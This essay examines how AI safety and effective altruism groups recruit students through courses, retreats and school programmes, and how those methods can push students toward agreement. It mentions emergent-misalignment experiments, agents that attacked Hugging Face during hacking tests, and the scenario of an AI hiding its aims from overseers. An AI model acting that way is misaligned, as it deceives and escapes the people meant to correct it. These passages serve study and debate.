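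Someone from the club should read the comments every day for the first week or two, when most questions are likely to arrive, and the club should budget for that time. That person should reply in the club's name, pin corrections at the top, and leave criticism up but remove threats and abuse. If a viewer writes that nothing matters any more, the reply should tell her where she can talk to someone rather than link to the course.

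## Teaching the case for catastrophe in an introductory course

A student who came to the first talk for the boba tea may go on to an introductory fellowship, where she spends six or eight weeks reading about AI risk and discussing it with a few other newcomers and a facilitator, usually also a student. This should be the fairest part of recruitment, because she has time to think and, unlike someone watching a video, can object to a step in the argument and expect an answer. The course can still steer her by the order of its topics, its choice of readings, how the facilitator treats doubt, and what the club later offers students who agree.

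### Eight weeks at Columbia

Dave Banerjee facilitated one of these courses before he resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group in 2023. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* he parodies it week by week. The facilitator first tells a student that she can change the world with her time and money, then that some charities are far better than others, and then that she should empathize with animals. In week four the facilitator tells her that the world might end and that she should take this more seriously than anything so far. In week five she should care about people who don't exist yet, and if she finds that weird, she should take ideas more seriously. In week six the facilitator tells her that AI is going to kill everyone and that she should work on it, because the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours told the facilitator to say so. In week seven she can share her own opinions,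 but the facilitator lectures her if she criticizes the movement. In week eight the facilitator tells her to go to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Banerjee admits he is exaggerating, but thinks the parody is close to what happens when the facilitator is new and excited. A commenter objected that the official guides tell facilitators to help the discussion along and not to argue for a view. The guides may well say this, but Banerjee was describing what facilitators do.

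The order of topics matters even if the facilitator does everything right. By week five, students have accepted several surprising claims, and accepting them has started to look like what good participants do. A student who doubts the next one seems to be failing at a skill. The course gives students a week for their own opinions only near the end, when those who found the arguments weakest may have stopped coming.

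Students can guess the conclusion of an AI safety club's course from the club's name, but the course can still introduce objections too late. If they all come in week seven, students spend weeks building on a claim before hearing what might be wrong with it. It would be better to discuss each objection in the same session as the claim it disputes.

Commenters also argued about whether to teach the frightening material to beginners. One new organizer wanted to shorten the course and make existential risk optional, because he thought so much strangeness at once might have scared him away. Another replied that leaving it out would be less honest, since students would find AI jobs on the movement's job boards and wonder why nobody had mentioned the subject. His own group kept the readings on why AI may be hard to control but made the ones about careers optional. AI safety clubs could do the same,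 so that students can study the argument without also having to think about a job.

### Two students out of five

In the last week of a course he was facilitating, Banerjee asked the five participants which problem they considered most pressing. Two picked AI safety, two picked global health and one picked climate change. The two who chose AI safety had never studied AI or worked in it, so he thought something had probably gone wrong in their reasoning. He still pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops on existential risk and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three.

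One commenter thought two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, which seems right, since most of the group had resisted whatever pressure there was. Another asked whether people need a background in climate science to decide that climate change matters most. Banerjee had made an exception for mainstream causes, but the same commenter pointed out that this only means deferring to society, which doesn't choose its causes very carefully either.

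Lack of expertise is therefore a poor test of whether a student has reasoned badly. One commenter proposed a better test, which is whether she can explain her view in her own words or falls back on phrases she has heard. Banerjee doesn't say how his two students would have done on it.

His choice of whom to follow up is harder to defend, and it would matter even if both students had reasoned well. Suppose ten groups of five split as his did, and the club keeps in touch only with the people who chose AI safety. Even if none of the facilitators were persuasive, the club ends up with 20 members who all agree, although 30 of the 50 participants reached a different view. Next year's newcomers meet the 20 and conclude that this is what people think once they have studied the question.

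Banerjee suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence people, and thinks most of those who become highly engaged already shared much of the movement's outlook. If so, training facilitators to be neutral would make discussions fairer but might barely change the membership, and clubs would do more good by changing whom they invite to the next event. An AI safety club can fairly offer research places only to people who want to do safety research, but it has no similar reason to stop inviting sceptics to dinner.

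### The syllabus or the company

A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's online courses team replied in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that the standard syllabus already covered other causes, including a long list of possible ones in week seven. The commenter guessed that much of the trouble came from how people treat one another, which a new syllabus would not fix.

Several stories in the same discussion fit this guess. Banerjee found that people at events rewarded him for saying he cared about AI safety, but now he has to justify himself when he says he doesn't. Some commenters had the opposite experience with senior members, who pressed them to defend opinions the senior members shared. One commenter thought the lax standard was mostly found among student leaders and other students, the people a beginner meets. Another recalled a new member of a university group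 who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause but, when asked what they actually thought, named mental health.

A facilitator in Cyprus who teaches the movement's introductory course online offers the most useful comparison. His participants have no club to impress, and he says they go in different directions, some to AI safety and others to climate change, biological risks or founding charities. He hasn't published any counts, and people who take an online course at home may differ from Columbia undergraduates in many other ways. Clubs could easily run a similar comparison by swapping facilitators with another campus for one group and holding it online. If those students reached more varied conclusions than the ones who met in person, the club would have some reason to think its social life was part of what persuaded students.

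The readings still matter, because students can't weigh objections they haven't read. One commenter had used an AI safety reading list from an effective altruism group and found no substantive criticism in it. When critical pieces appear, he said, they tend to be by people who accept the conclusion and are presenting the other side for the sake of rigour.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* helps to explain why. Much of the field's work happens in nonprofits and companies, and some researchers publish mainly on the forum LessWrong, where outside academics may never see it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told the magazine that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer had little to gain from the criticism, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving,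 also funds much of the field.

Restricting the syllabus to peer-reviewed papers wouldn't help much, because nearly all of machine learning now moves faster than journals do. A commenter on Banerjee's essay suggested pairing each article with one that argues the opposite, but warned that this would take a lot of work. Most clubs couldn't manage it, but BlueDot Impact, whose curricula many of them already use, would have to do it only once.

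### What Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues found

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied the wider community that produces the readings. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

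The main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might hear the argument in a club, read forecasts on a forum, and take career advice from people who accept those forecasts. She would hear the same conclusion from three sources and might not realize how closely they were connected. Later, she might write something for next year's students to read.

The study opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company. Jacob Coxon's career looks much like this. But the researchers described the field's forums, papers and competitions and did not observe club courses, so their work can't show how often a course changes anyone's mind or whether it does so unfairly.

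The study's review process also calls for some caution. In an interview titled *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of the special issue said that many of its papers had struggled to find a publisher and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. They said earlier reviewers had objected to papers that discussed power or seemed too negative about the AI community. Those objections may have been unfair, but review by fellow contributors is awkward for a study that finds another group too closed.

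In the same interview, Ahmed says that the AI safety community lacks the disclosures people expect of research funded by tobacco companies, for example. She and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention links to effective altruism. A club can address this complaint by stating who chose the readings and who pays for the course in two lines at the top of its syllabus.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of Ahmed and colleagues' diagnosis, including the worry that a close-knit field may come to think alike, but points out that they set no minimum standards for research. It proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could check claims without trusting the researchers.

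Others doubt that the field thinks alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with safety experts, who answered from their own worldviews and tried not to defer to others. They disagreed more than an outsider might expect. William MacAskill likewise wrote in a comment on Banerjee's essay that core researchers are often much less certain than "the vibe" suggests, and that most of those at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were sceptical about existential risk from AI. This is a good answer to the charge of uniformity, but it makes the introductory courses look worse, because if researchers disagree and beginners don't, the disagreement isn't reaching the students.

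Ahmed now describes these ideas as "pretty niche" but says they have spread through the media and into policy. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential figures in AI come from the safety field, which could lead a newcomer to mistake their views for a consensus. Calling the ideas niche is harder to defend now that so many researchers in the AI Impacts survey share the worry. She still has some room to disagree because the survey's response rate was low, and a worry can be widely shared without being a consensus.

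### How organizers have answered

The Centre for Effective Altruism's university team tried to solve the problem by having would-be organizers respond to counterarguments in interviews. In a comment on Banerjee's essay, Jessica McCurdy admitted that the wrong people sometimes got through. Her team also accepted some students who hadn't yet grasped an important argument, as long as they knew they hadn't. That is reasonable for a student club, but an interview shows only that an organizer can discuss objections with someone deciding whether to support him, and he may be less patient with a sceptical first-year student in week seven.

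McCurdy had also given organizers a talk that used invented characters. Skeptical Serena asks whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of what they do. Zealous Zack tells her that 20-year studies show it is working and moves on to the next person, so Serena leaves and Agreeable Allen stays. Exclusionary Enid tells a student who wants to work on conflict between great powers that such a conflict is unlikely to kill everyone. She privately decides that he can't reason well, because he disagrees with people she considers very smart. Enid is probably the bigger danger in an AI safety course, because she may know the counterarguments and would do fine in the interview.

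In August 2023, soon after Banerjee's essay appeared, organizers also began to discuss a list of more practical proposals. Clubs should do the reading during the meeting, since people who only skim it tend to leave believing the conclusion without knowing the argument. Facilitators should ask participants to summarize the reading and argue for or against it. When they quote surveys of researchers, they should add how much experts disagree, and they should not go into a conversation aiming to persuade anyone. They should invite disagreement but push back on bad ideas from either side.

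The same proposals include some reasons against discussing the case carefully. People may do useful safety work without understanding why it matters, and careful discussion may leave some of them confused and idle. Both are possible, but people in the first group would be relying on deference, which means holding a belief because trusted people hold it, without having weighed the reasons. An employer may not mind, but a student who is about to choose a career because of the belief has more to lose if it's wrong, and she can't tell when to change her mind if she never knew the reasons for it.

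### A professor's course

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, announced a course, CS 2881: AI Safety, for autumn 2025. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* notes that predictions about AI range from utopia to catastrophe and sets out nine scenarios. In one, AI stalls and life goes on much as before. Others involve an arms race, mass unemployment or rule by a rich few, and only one ends with AI taking over and killing up to seven billion people. Barak had an AI model supply the figures for economic growth and life expectancy in each scenario, and he warns that they are only illustrative.

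Barak also gives students a way to check a forecaster. As an example of underestimating progress, he cites the well-known safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at less than 8%. Christiano has also given a 15% chance that someone will build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2030. Barak leaves readers to decide how the first forecast bears on the second.

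Places were limited, and applicants had to do homework before term: reproducing a version of an experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers train a model to behave badly on one narrow task and find that it also behaves badly on unrelated ones. Harvard and MIT students could claim back up to $40 in computing costs. A student who has done this no longer has to take a facilitator's word that training can have unintended effects. That is only a small part of the argument, and she may still think that extinction is far-fetched.

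A professor can steer students too. Barak says his course will concentrate on avoiding the catastrophic end of the range, and a student may hesitate to contradict the person grading her. Course credit doesn't guarantee balance either, since Gabriel Mukobi's student-led seminar at Stanford also carried credit. The more important difference between professors and clubs is that a professor's job doesn't depend on how many students change careers. Clubs can't easily copy that independence, and they shouldn't demand programming skills from first-year students who only want to know whether to worry. But they can present the same range of scenarios, and a club with technical members could run the experiment on a laptop in front of everyone.

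### One session on extinction risk

This plan is for about eight students and takes 90 minutes. Organizers have suggested several of its parts, but nobody has tested the whole plan.

1. *Introduction (5 minutes).* The facilitator says what the club believes, who chose the readings and who pays for the course. He adds that nobody has to reach a view today.
2. *Private statement (5 minutes).* Students fill in an anonymous form on their phones, with a made-up word in place of a name so that the club can match it to a later one. It asks for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, how sure they are, and their main reason. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.
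3. *Reading (20 minutes).* Everyone reads two short texts of equal length, one making the case and one rejecting it. Nobody has to prepare, so the students who did the homework have no advantage over those who had an exam.
4. *Summary (10 minutes).* A participant explains the case for worrying in her own words, preferably someone who doubts it. Other students correct her before the facilitator does.
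5. *Objection (20 minutes).* Someone argues the strongest objection as well as it can be argued, and the others try to answer it.
6. *Discussion (20 minutes).* The facilitator mostly asks questions. When a student agrees with the club, he asks for her reasons just as he would if she disagreed.
7. *Second statement (5 minutes).* Students answer the same questions again and add what would change their minds.
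8. *Close (5 minutes).* The facilitator gives the date of the next meeting. He doesn't show an application link or mention jobs.

The club can borrow more questions from Kestin and Soares, who asked their Harvard audience how strongly they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This question is worth asking separately because a student may think the risk is small and still want someone to work on it. Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had heard about the subject before that day.

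The objection is the hardest part to do well. The ideal speaker is a guest who believes it, such as a doctoral student in machine learning who has read the argument and isn't impressed. If the club can't find one, the facilitator should give the job to a participant openly. One of Banerjee's commenters had heard from a professor that students are increasingly afraid to make the best case for a view they don't hold, in case people think it's theirs. The speaker might say something like this:

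> I can imagine AI causing human extinction, but I don't see why I should think it's likely. The argument is that we can't tell what these systems want, and that they'll probably want something terrible for us. But they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If you ask one how to save water in your grandmother's garden, it won't suggest paving it over. When these systems do go wrong, people usually notice and fix the problem. To cause extinction, a system would have to hide its aims until nobody could stop it, while thousands of people were looking for exactly that.

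A student could answer that understanding what people want is different from doing it, and mention the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The speaker could reply that OpenAI was testing those agents for hacking skill, and that breaking into a company is far short of killing everyone. The facilitator doesn't need to settle this. If he always has the last word, the students will learn that the club lets them object before it gives them the right answer.

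He should look at the forms only after the course has ended, so that he isn't tempted to guess who wrote what and try to recruit the most worried students. Eight answers can't show much anyway. Higher estimates don't make the session a success, but they don't prove it was unfair either, since newcomers' estimates also rose at the Harvard event, which included counterarguments. If estimates rise in every group for a year, though, the club should ask an outside sceptic to sit in and say whether the objections were any good.

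The club can wait a week before sending the application link, because a student who has just written down a 40% chance of extinction may feel like a hypocrite if she doesn't apply for something. It should then send the link to all eight students, in a message that also offers something to those who weren't convinced, such as a machine learning study group or an invitation to argue the objection at the next course.

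## Running retreats and asking for commitment

Clubs tend to offer retreats to students who have just finished an introductory course. The retreats usually last a weekend and sometimes five days. A student on a retreat eats dinner and breakfast with the people who made the argument about extinction, whereas after a 90-minute classroom discussion she can walk home and ask her housemates what they think.

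Organizers like retreats because people change their plans there. In 2022 one organizer urged university groups to make retreats a top priority. The organizer had met many people who had agreed with effective altruism's ideas for some time but did nothing about them until they went on a retreat. This is plausible, because students rarely get two free days to think about what they want to do with their lives, and few of them know anyone who works on AI safety for a living.

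Showing that the change does students good is harder. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post Mortem* describes a weekend in April 2022 for students from four universities who had recently finished a course. The organizers surveyed attendees and concluded that the retreat was valuable. But students would probably have called it valuable whether it had helped them think or swept them along. The organizer who had recommended more retreats withdrew the advice in August 2023, partly because retreats cost more than expected and partly because Dave Banerjee, the Columbia president who resigned, had a point in criticizing the advice.

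### Banerjee's week in San Francisco

Banerjee took Columbia's introductory course in the spring of his first year. About three months after he got involved, organizers flew him to San Francisco for an EA Global conference and then a retreat that seemed exclusive. He loved the conference but felt lost at the retreat, where people discussed strange ideas he knew nothing about. He nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much, but nearly everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. Several months later, after a second look at the movement's critics, he decided that he had been taken in.

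His caution didn't protect him because he applied it to one conversation at a time. A dozen opinions, even discounted, add up to considerable evidence if the people holding them reached them separately. The people at a retreat for community builders probably hadn't, since most would have read the same books and heard the same talks.

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee argues that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system". A newcomer in an unfamiliar place would stand out if she disagreed with the speakers, so she keeps quiet. Confident people then spend days telling her about subjects she knows little about. She could look for counterarguments in her room, but she came to meet people, so she trusts the speakers for the time being. If she does check their claims at home, she will already believe them. The approval Banerjee got for saying he cared about AI safety also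 encourages agreement. A free flight and a short guest list can do the same, because a student who feels chosen may not want to disappoint the people who chose her.

Banerjee's own experience is also some of the best evidence against his theory. He later ran a retreat for newcomers to the movement from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and Penn. He thought the social side went well, but he didn't convince any of the students to take effective altruism seriously, and he felt he had failed. If a few days away were enough to stop students from thinking critically, some of them should have been persuaded. The retreats may have had different effects because he was a newcomer among believers in San Francisco, whereas the students at his own retreat had other newcomers around them. Two retreats are too few to be sure, but an organizer who wants students to feel free to disagree could bring more students and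 fewer staff.

Jessica McCurdy, whose team had run a summit that Banerjee attended, apologized to him and called retreats "high-variance". She thinks they give people time to think about big ideas and make a career change seem possible by introducing people who have made one, and she disputed that they work mainly by disabling judgement. She often felt that she didn't belong at her own first retreats. She thinks that was bad but doesn't regret going, and she was glad to have a community at home that could push back on what she had heard. She recommends that everyone who goes on a retreat have other friends to return to and a safe way to leave. That advice makes most sense if retreats sometimes lead people to go further than they would on their own.

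Another commenter, who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, conceded that its workshops had deliberately used the same intensive atmosphere to make people more willing to change their minds. The commenter considered this risky but acceptable because the workshops taught ways of thinking rather than conclusions. Many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk, but the commenter never heard anyone discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety. After reading that university retreats were using this atmosphere to promote a cause, the commenter became much more doubtful about continuing to recruit students this way.

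An AI safety club will inevitably have a view on AI risk, and staff who share it will probably mention it over dinner even if it isn't on the timetable. But the club can choose what to teach when students are tired and far from home. It could have them practise forecasting or critiquing a research paper at the retreat, and leave the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe to the weekly course, where students have six days between sessions to check it.

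### What the Unification Church studies found

The best evidence on whether several days of company and argument can override people's judgement comes from the Unification Church, a religious movement founded by Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s many people believed that the church brainwashed young adults at residential workshops. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their grown children and lock them up until they gave up the church. The comparison is useful because researchers counted outcomes at the workshops, and because the church used stronger methods than anything Banerjee describes. AI safety clubs are not cults, and the comparison does not depend on their resembling one.

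*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie*, lists some of those methods. Hosts smothered guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church. In America, 18% of members admitted they hadn't known it was Moon's church until after they joined.

Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Sexton reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

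The researcher Marc Galanter got similar results from 104 people who attended the church's 21-day sequence of workshops in the United States. He reported in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. The joiners did not accept the church's beliefs more strongly or feel closer to the group than people who stayed past the first weekend and then left, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group. Only about nine people joined, so the difference in outside ties is suggestive at best.

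Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects were reversible. The church's hosts hid things from their guests and never left them alone, yet they failed to keep nine out of ten, so a weekend with an AI safety club is unlikely to overpower most students.

Banerjee could still be right about a milder effect, since he changed his opinion, which is a much smaller step than joining a church full-time. About a fifth of Galanter's subjects left late in the sequence even though they believed as much as the people who joined, so a count of joiners misses many people who had come to agree or already did. Supporters of the brainwashing theory also point out that a method can work powerfully on a few people without working on everyone, and that 4% is a lot of people to turn into full-time members after one short workshop. Barker and Galanter both compared members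 with people outside the church, but those comparisons don't show how many would have joined without a workshop, for example after reading about the church at home.

Organizers also can't use the numbers as a benchmark. Students on an AI safety retreat have usually taken a course and applied to come, so more of them will agree with the club for good reasons. A retreat where half the students decide to work on AI safety hasn't necessarily used more pressure than the church did.

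Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, gives organizers a better reason to worry. Galanti, an anthropologist, attended a three-day church workshop in Northern California under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing and didn't find it, but the members still influenced her, subtly and powerfully, by socializing with her. This is only one person's account, but she was on her guard, and a first-year student on a retreat probably wouldn't be.

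Personal accounts, whether critical or favorable, need some caution. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that psychologists and psychiatrists tended to support the brainwashing theory, while sociologists tended to dismiss it. Its supporters relied heavily on former members, especially those whom deprogrammers had worked on. People who left on their own condemned the movements much less. Barker had a side in this dispute, since she had defended scholars who attended conferences sponsored by the Unification Church. She also reports that people's stories of joining and leaving become more selective over time. That could apply both to Banerjee, who wrote after he had left, and to organizers who say that a retreat changed their lives.

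### The Global Challenges Project's workshops

In December 2024 the Global Challenges Project announced six three-day workshops for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley, for students interested in AI safety and biosecurity. The project's listing for one of them, *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, gives a ticket price of $35, including meals and accommodation. Some students who couldn't otherwise attend can get help with travel. Each workshop has 20 to 35 people. The last one scheduled was in Oxford on December 19–22, 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the workshops have continued in 2026, so students would need to check for current dates.

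In *Advice for Applying to Our Workshops*, the project recommends that students read introductory material on AI and biological risks before they apply. Students who do this won't meet every idea for the first time in a room full of people who accept it, as Banerjee did. But the project chose the readings, so students would do well to also read a critic they have picked themselves.

The dates of a workshop matter too. Global Challenges Project's *Existential Risk Workshop* advertised an earlier free event in Berkeley over the Thanksgiving break. A student with nowhere to go that week might be delighted to attend. But many American students spend the break with their families, who are likely to ask what this club is and why it wants to fly their child to California. Common sense is a better reason to choose another weekend than Galanter's finding about outside ties, which supports the choice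 only weakly.

### Planning the weekend

A club that takes students to a hostel for a weekend should invite a sceptic for the whole stay, since a visitor who speaks on Saturday morning and leaves can't answer what the staff say at dinner. Barker found that church members could talk to her about their doubts because she lived with them but wasn't one of them. They saw other outsiders as satanic, and fellow members might feel obliged to report the doubts. Students on a retreat have far less to fear, but they may also find it easier to admit doubts to someone who doesn't run the club. On Sunday the organizers can ask everyone to write down the best objection they heard, and if most students can't think of one, the sceptic made little difference.

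Students need at least two hours of free time in daylight each day, with not even optional events scheduled, and enough sleep to argue properly the next morning. Late-night conversations are often the best part of a retreat, and organizers shouldn't try to prevent them, but they should make sure that nobody who goes to bed at ten misses anything important. It is a bad sign if students doze through Sunday's sessions. It is also a bad sign if nobody skips a session all weekend, because among 24 students someone will usually want to go for a walk instead.

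Students should keep their phones, and the organizers should choose a place with a signal so that students can call a skeptical friend. Each student should hold her own return ticket and know when the buses run, so that she can leave without asking an organizer for a lift and having to explain why. An anonymous form afterwards can ask whether she ever wanted to go home and whether she felt able to. If even one student wanted to leave but felt unable to, that is enough reason to change the arrangements.

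Nobody should ask for an application, a promise or a show of hands during the retreat. The wait afterwards should depend on how much the student would be giving up. A week is enough for a free course, but a summer research programme needs two or three. Before agreeing to run the club or change career, a student should have a full term to think and should talk to someone who has no connection to the club. No experiment supports these exact periods, but Banerjee's case shows that a week can be far too short. He became president of Columbia's group shortly after returning from San Francisco, and needed several months to change his mind. Leaving university is an even bigger decision, and a waiting period alone isn't enough protection.

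A two-week pause would take up only about 4% of the year even under Jacob Coxon's one-year deadline, though organizers who expect advanced AI very soon may feel that they can't wait. If an outside programme closes on the Monday after the retreat, the club should move the retreat or tell students beforehand so that they can apply before they come. The club can use the dates on the application forms to check whether the rule is working. A rush of applications on Sunday night means that someone has been asking early, and several withdrawals over the next few months suggest that the wait was too short.

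The follow-up message should treat "no" as a good outcome. Banerjee knew that converting people wasn't supposed to be the goal of his retreat, and he still felt like a failure when nobody converted. It helps to decide beforehand that the weekend has succeeded if each student can say what she thinks and why. Two weeks later, all 24 students could get the same email:

> Thanks for coming to the retreat. We said we wouldn't ask you for anything for two weeks, and those two weeks are now up. If you'd like to apply for the summer research programme, the link is below and you have until the end of the month. Before you do, please talk it over with someone who knows you well and wasn't at the retreat. If you've decided that this work isn't for you, or that we're wrong about the danger, that's a perfectly good outcome. We'd be interested to hear why, but you don't have to tell us. Either way, you're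 still invited to dinner on Thursday.

If the club tells students they are still welcome after saying no, that has to be true. A university officer can check by comparing the retreat's attendance list with the invitations to the club's next few social events. If the only attendees invited are those who applied for something, the others will have learned that their welcome depended on applying. The club can also ask students on Friday, on Sunday and again three months later how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If their estimates jump over the weekend and then drift back, the jump was probably due in part to the retreat's atmosphere.

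## Standards for minors and first-year students

A two-week pause after a retreat is enough only if the student can judge the matter well once she has gone home and slept. That seems true of most third-year students. A 15-year-old needs a parent's permission to go on the retreat, and the organisers have duties towards her that they don't have towards adults. First-year students need a different kind of care. Nearly all can legally sign up for whatever they like, but in October many know hardly anyone at university, and some haven't chosen what to study.

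### What changes below 18

People under 18 are minors in most countries. A minor can decide for herself whether an argument convinces her, but organizers should expect to need a parent's agreement before they take her on a trip, keep her overnight or pay her. Organizers also take on safeguarding, the rules and duties that protect minors and vulnerable people in an organization's care. A club that has only dealt with adults is unlikely to have safeguarding rules.

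The *Safeguarding and Child Protection Policy* (2024) of MEI, a British charity that supports maths teaching, names someone to whom staff report concerns and explains what to do if a child discloses abuse. It also covers risk assessments, online tuition, social media contact and hiring. A club that plans to talk to children about extinction needs a policy at least as thorough as a maths charity's. A club that brings pupils onto campus should also check its university's rules. Leeds Beckett University's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Policy*, for example, tells staff to follow a code of conduct, report concerns about possible abuse and make reasonable efforts to involve parents.

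Organizers need rules about private contact as well as background checks, because a check finds only people with a record. ESPR, a European summer programme for high-school students, once had an assistant who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run the programme, wrote afterwards that he had persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission, then invited a student, who was a minor, to leave camp early and join him at the Burning Man festival. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go, and the centre believed that no students came to harm. Matthew van der Merwe quotes this account in a comment on Buck's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020) and calls it a terrible track record. With a written rule that no staff member may invite a student anywhere privately, the staff who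 objected wouldn't have had to argue the point.

### How teenagers judge risk

Teenagers reason well when they are calm. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Thinking skills reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint kept improving past 18. A 16-year-old can therefore probably follow the argument about AI roughly as well as an adult, but may be worse at deciding what to do about it when frightened.

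Fear seems to affect people slightly older too. For *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?* (2016), Alexandra Cohen and colleagues gave 110 people aged 13 to 25 the task of pressing a button for some faces and not others. When participants were expecting something unpleasant, those aged 18 to 21 controlled themselves less well than those over 21.

Young people are also more influenced by other people's opinions. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (2015), Lisa Knoll and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum to rate the risk of everyday situations. The visitors then saw a rating that supposedly came from other people, and rated the situation again. All age groups moved towards the other rating, but the effect shrank with age. The 12-to-14-year-olds followed teenagers' ratings more than adults' ratings. If a teacher asks a class for a show of hands on the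 chance of extinction, the result may therefore mostly reflect the views of the first few pupils to respond.

These tests were short and had low stakes, and no participant was weighing an argument about the future or choosing a career. The results are a reason for organizers not to ask frightened teenagers to make decisions in front of their friends, but they don't justify keeping the subject from teenagers altogether.

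### Programmes for school pupils

Most programmes that have taken AI risk to school pupils offer thinking skills, money or help with university, and include AI as one topic among several rather than leading with catastrophe. This is gentler than an email about extinction, but it also makes it harder for parents to see what the organizers hope to achieve.

The Atlas Fellowship, the most lavish of these programmes, launched in 2022 with a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme for about 100 students aged 14 to 19. By July of that year it had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $5 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its second year it cut the scholarship to $10,000. Its core sessions that year covered subjects such as reasoning, markets and mathematical modelling, and it listed risk from human-level AI as an elective, alongside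 climate change and ending poverty.

A SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had rejected questioned its $50,000 awards in *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*. The alumnus put the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per student and had heard from friends in the programme that many students' parents could already pay for college. One reader replied that $50,000 gives a young person the freedom to work on what matters to her. Another pointed out that a scholarship restricted to academic expenses gives little of that freedom. The alumnus seems right that a smaller sum would have attracted most of the same applicants. A large gift also puts a teenager in an awkward position if she comes to disagree with its donors.

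Atlas told students who funded it and named existential risks among the problems it cared about. Its funders described the program's purpose more directly. Open Philanthropy listed a $1.8 million grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists another $2 million under growing the effective altruism community on its grant page *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)* (2023). Parents deserve to know that purpose before they sign a consent form.

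The fellowship closed after two summers. Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) gives three reasons: funding had become harder to get, the programme had achieved less than its co-founder had hoped, and some of the staff wanted to work on AI safety themselves.

Non-Trivial is cheaper and runs online. Peter McIntyre, who previously worked at 80,000 Hours, founded it for people aged 14 to 20 who haven't started university. Fellows spend eight weeks researching a topic they choose. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* announced a $500 scholarship and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects. The scholarship later rose to $2,000. The programme received more than 35,000 applications in two years. The 132 fellows who finished in 2024 rated it 9.2 out of 10 for helping them consider how to make a difference, though people who finish a programme usually like it.

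Pupils on Non-Trivial's fellowship can study climate change if they want to. However, one of the organization's job advertisements describes its mission as building a community to solve the world's most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI". It is acceptable for an organization to hold this view and let pupils choose their own projects, but it should tell pupils about the view as plainly as it tells job applicants.

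Leaf, a British programme, has published the most about its own disappointments. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, Harris (2024) reports that participants in a 2022 residential course seemed to change their minds about which problems matter most, but few stayed involved. There was also some anecdotal evidence that teenagers felt overwhelmed. Harris gave a reader more details privately, which is understandable when they concern children, but it means other organizers can't learn from them. In 2023 Leaf compared accepted students with applicants it had narrowly rejected, three months after the course. The effect seemed too small to justify the cost, and Leaf stopped prioritizing residential courses.

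Leaf then moved its courses online, and each now takes five hours a week for five weeks. It taught 367 students in summer 2025 and planned to expand to the United States in 2026. Leaf's *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* lists an age range of 15 to 19 and a sliding fee that falls to zero for those who need it. One of the courses is about AI. STEM Learning's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, an advertisement for an earlier free version, promised talks on existential risk, help with university applications, and grants of up to £1,000 for alumni projects. A pupil might reasonably sign up for the interview practice. Leaf also refers alumni to BlueDot Impact and university effective altruism groups, so for some the course will be the first step into AI safety work.

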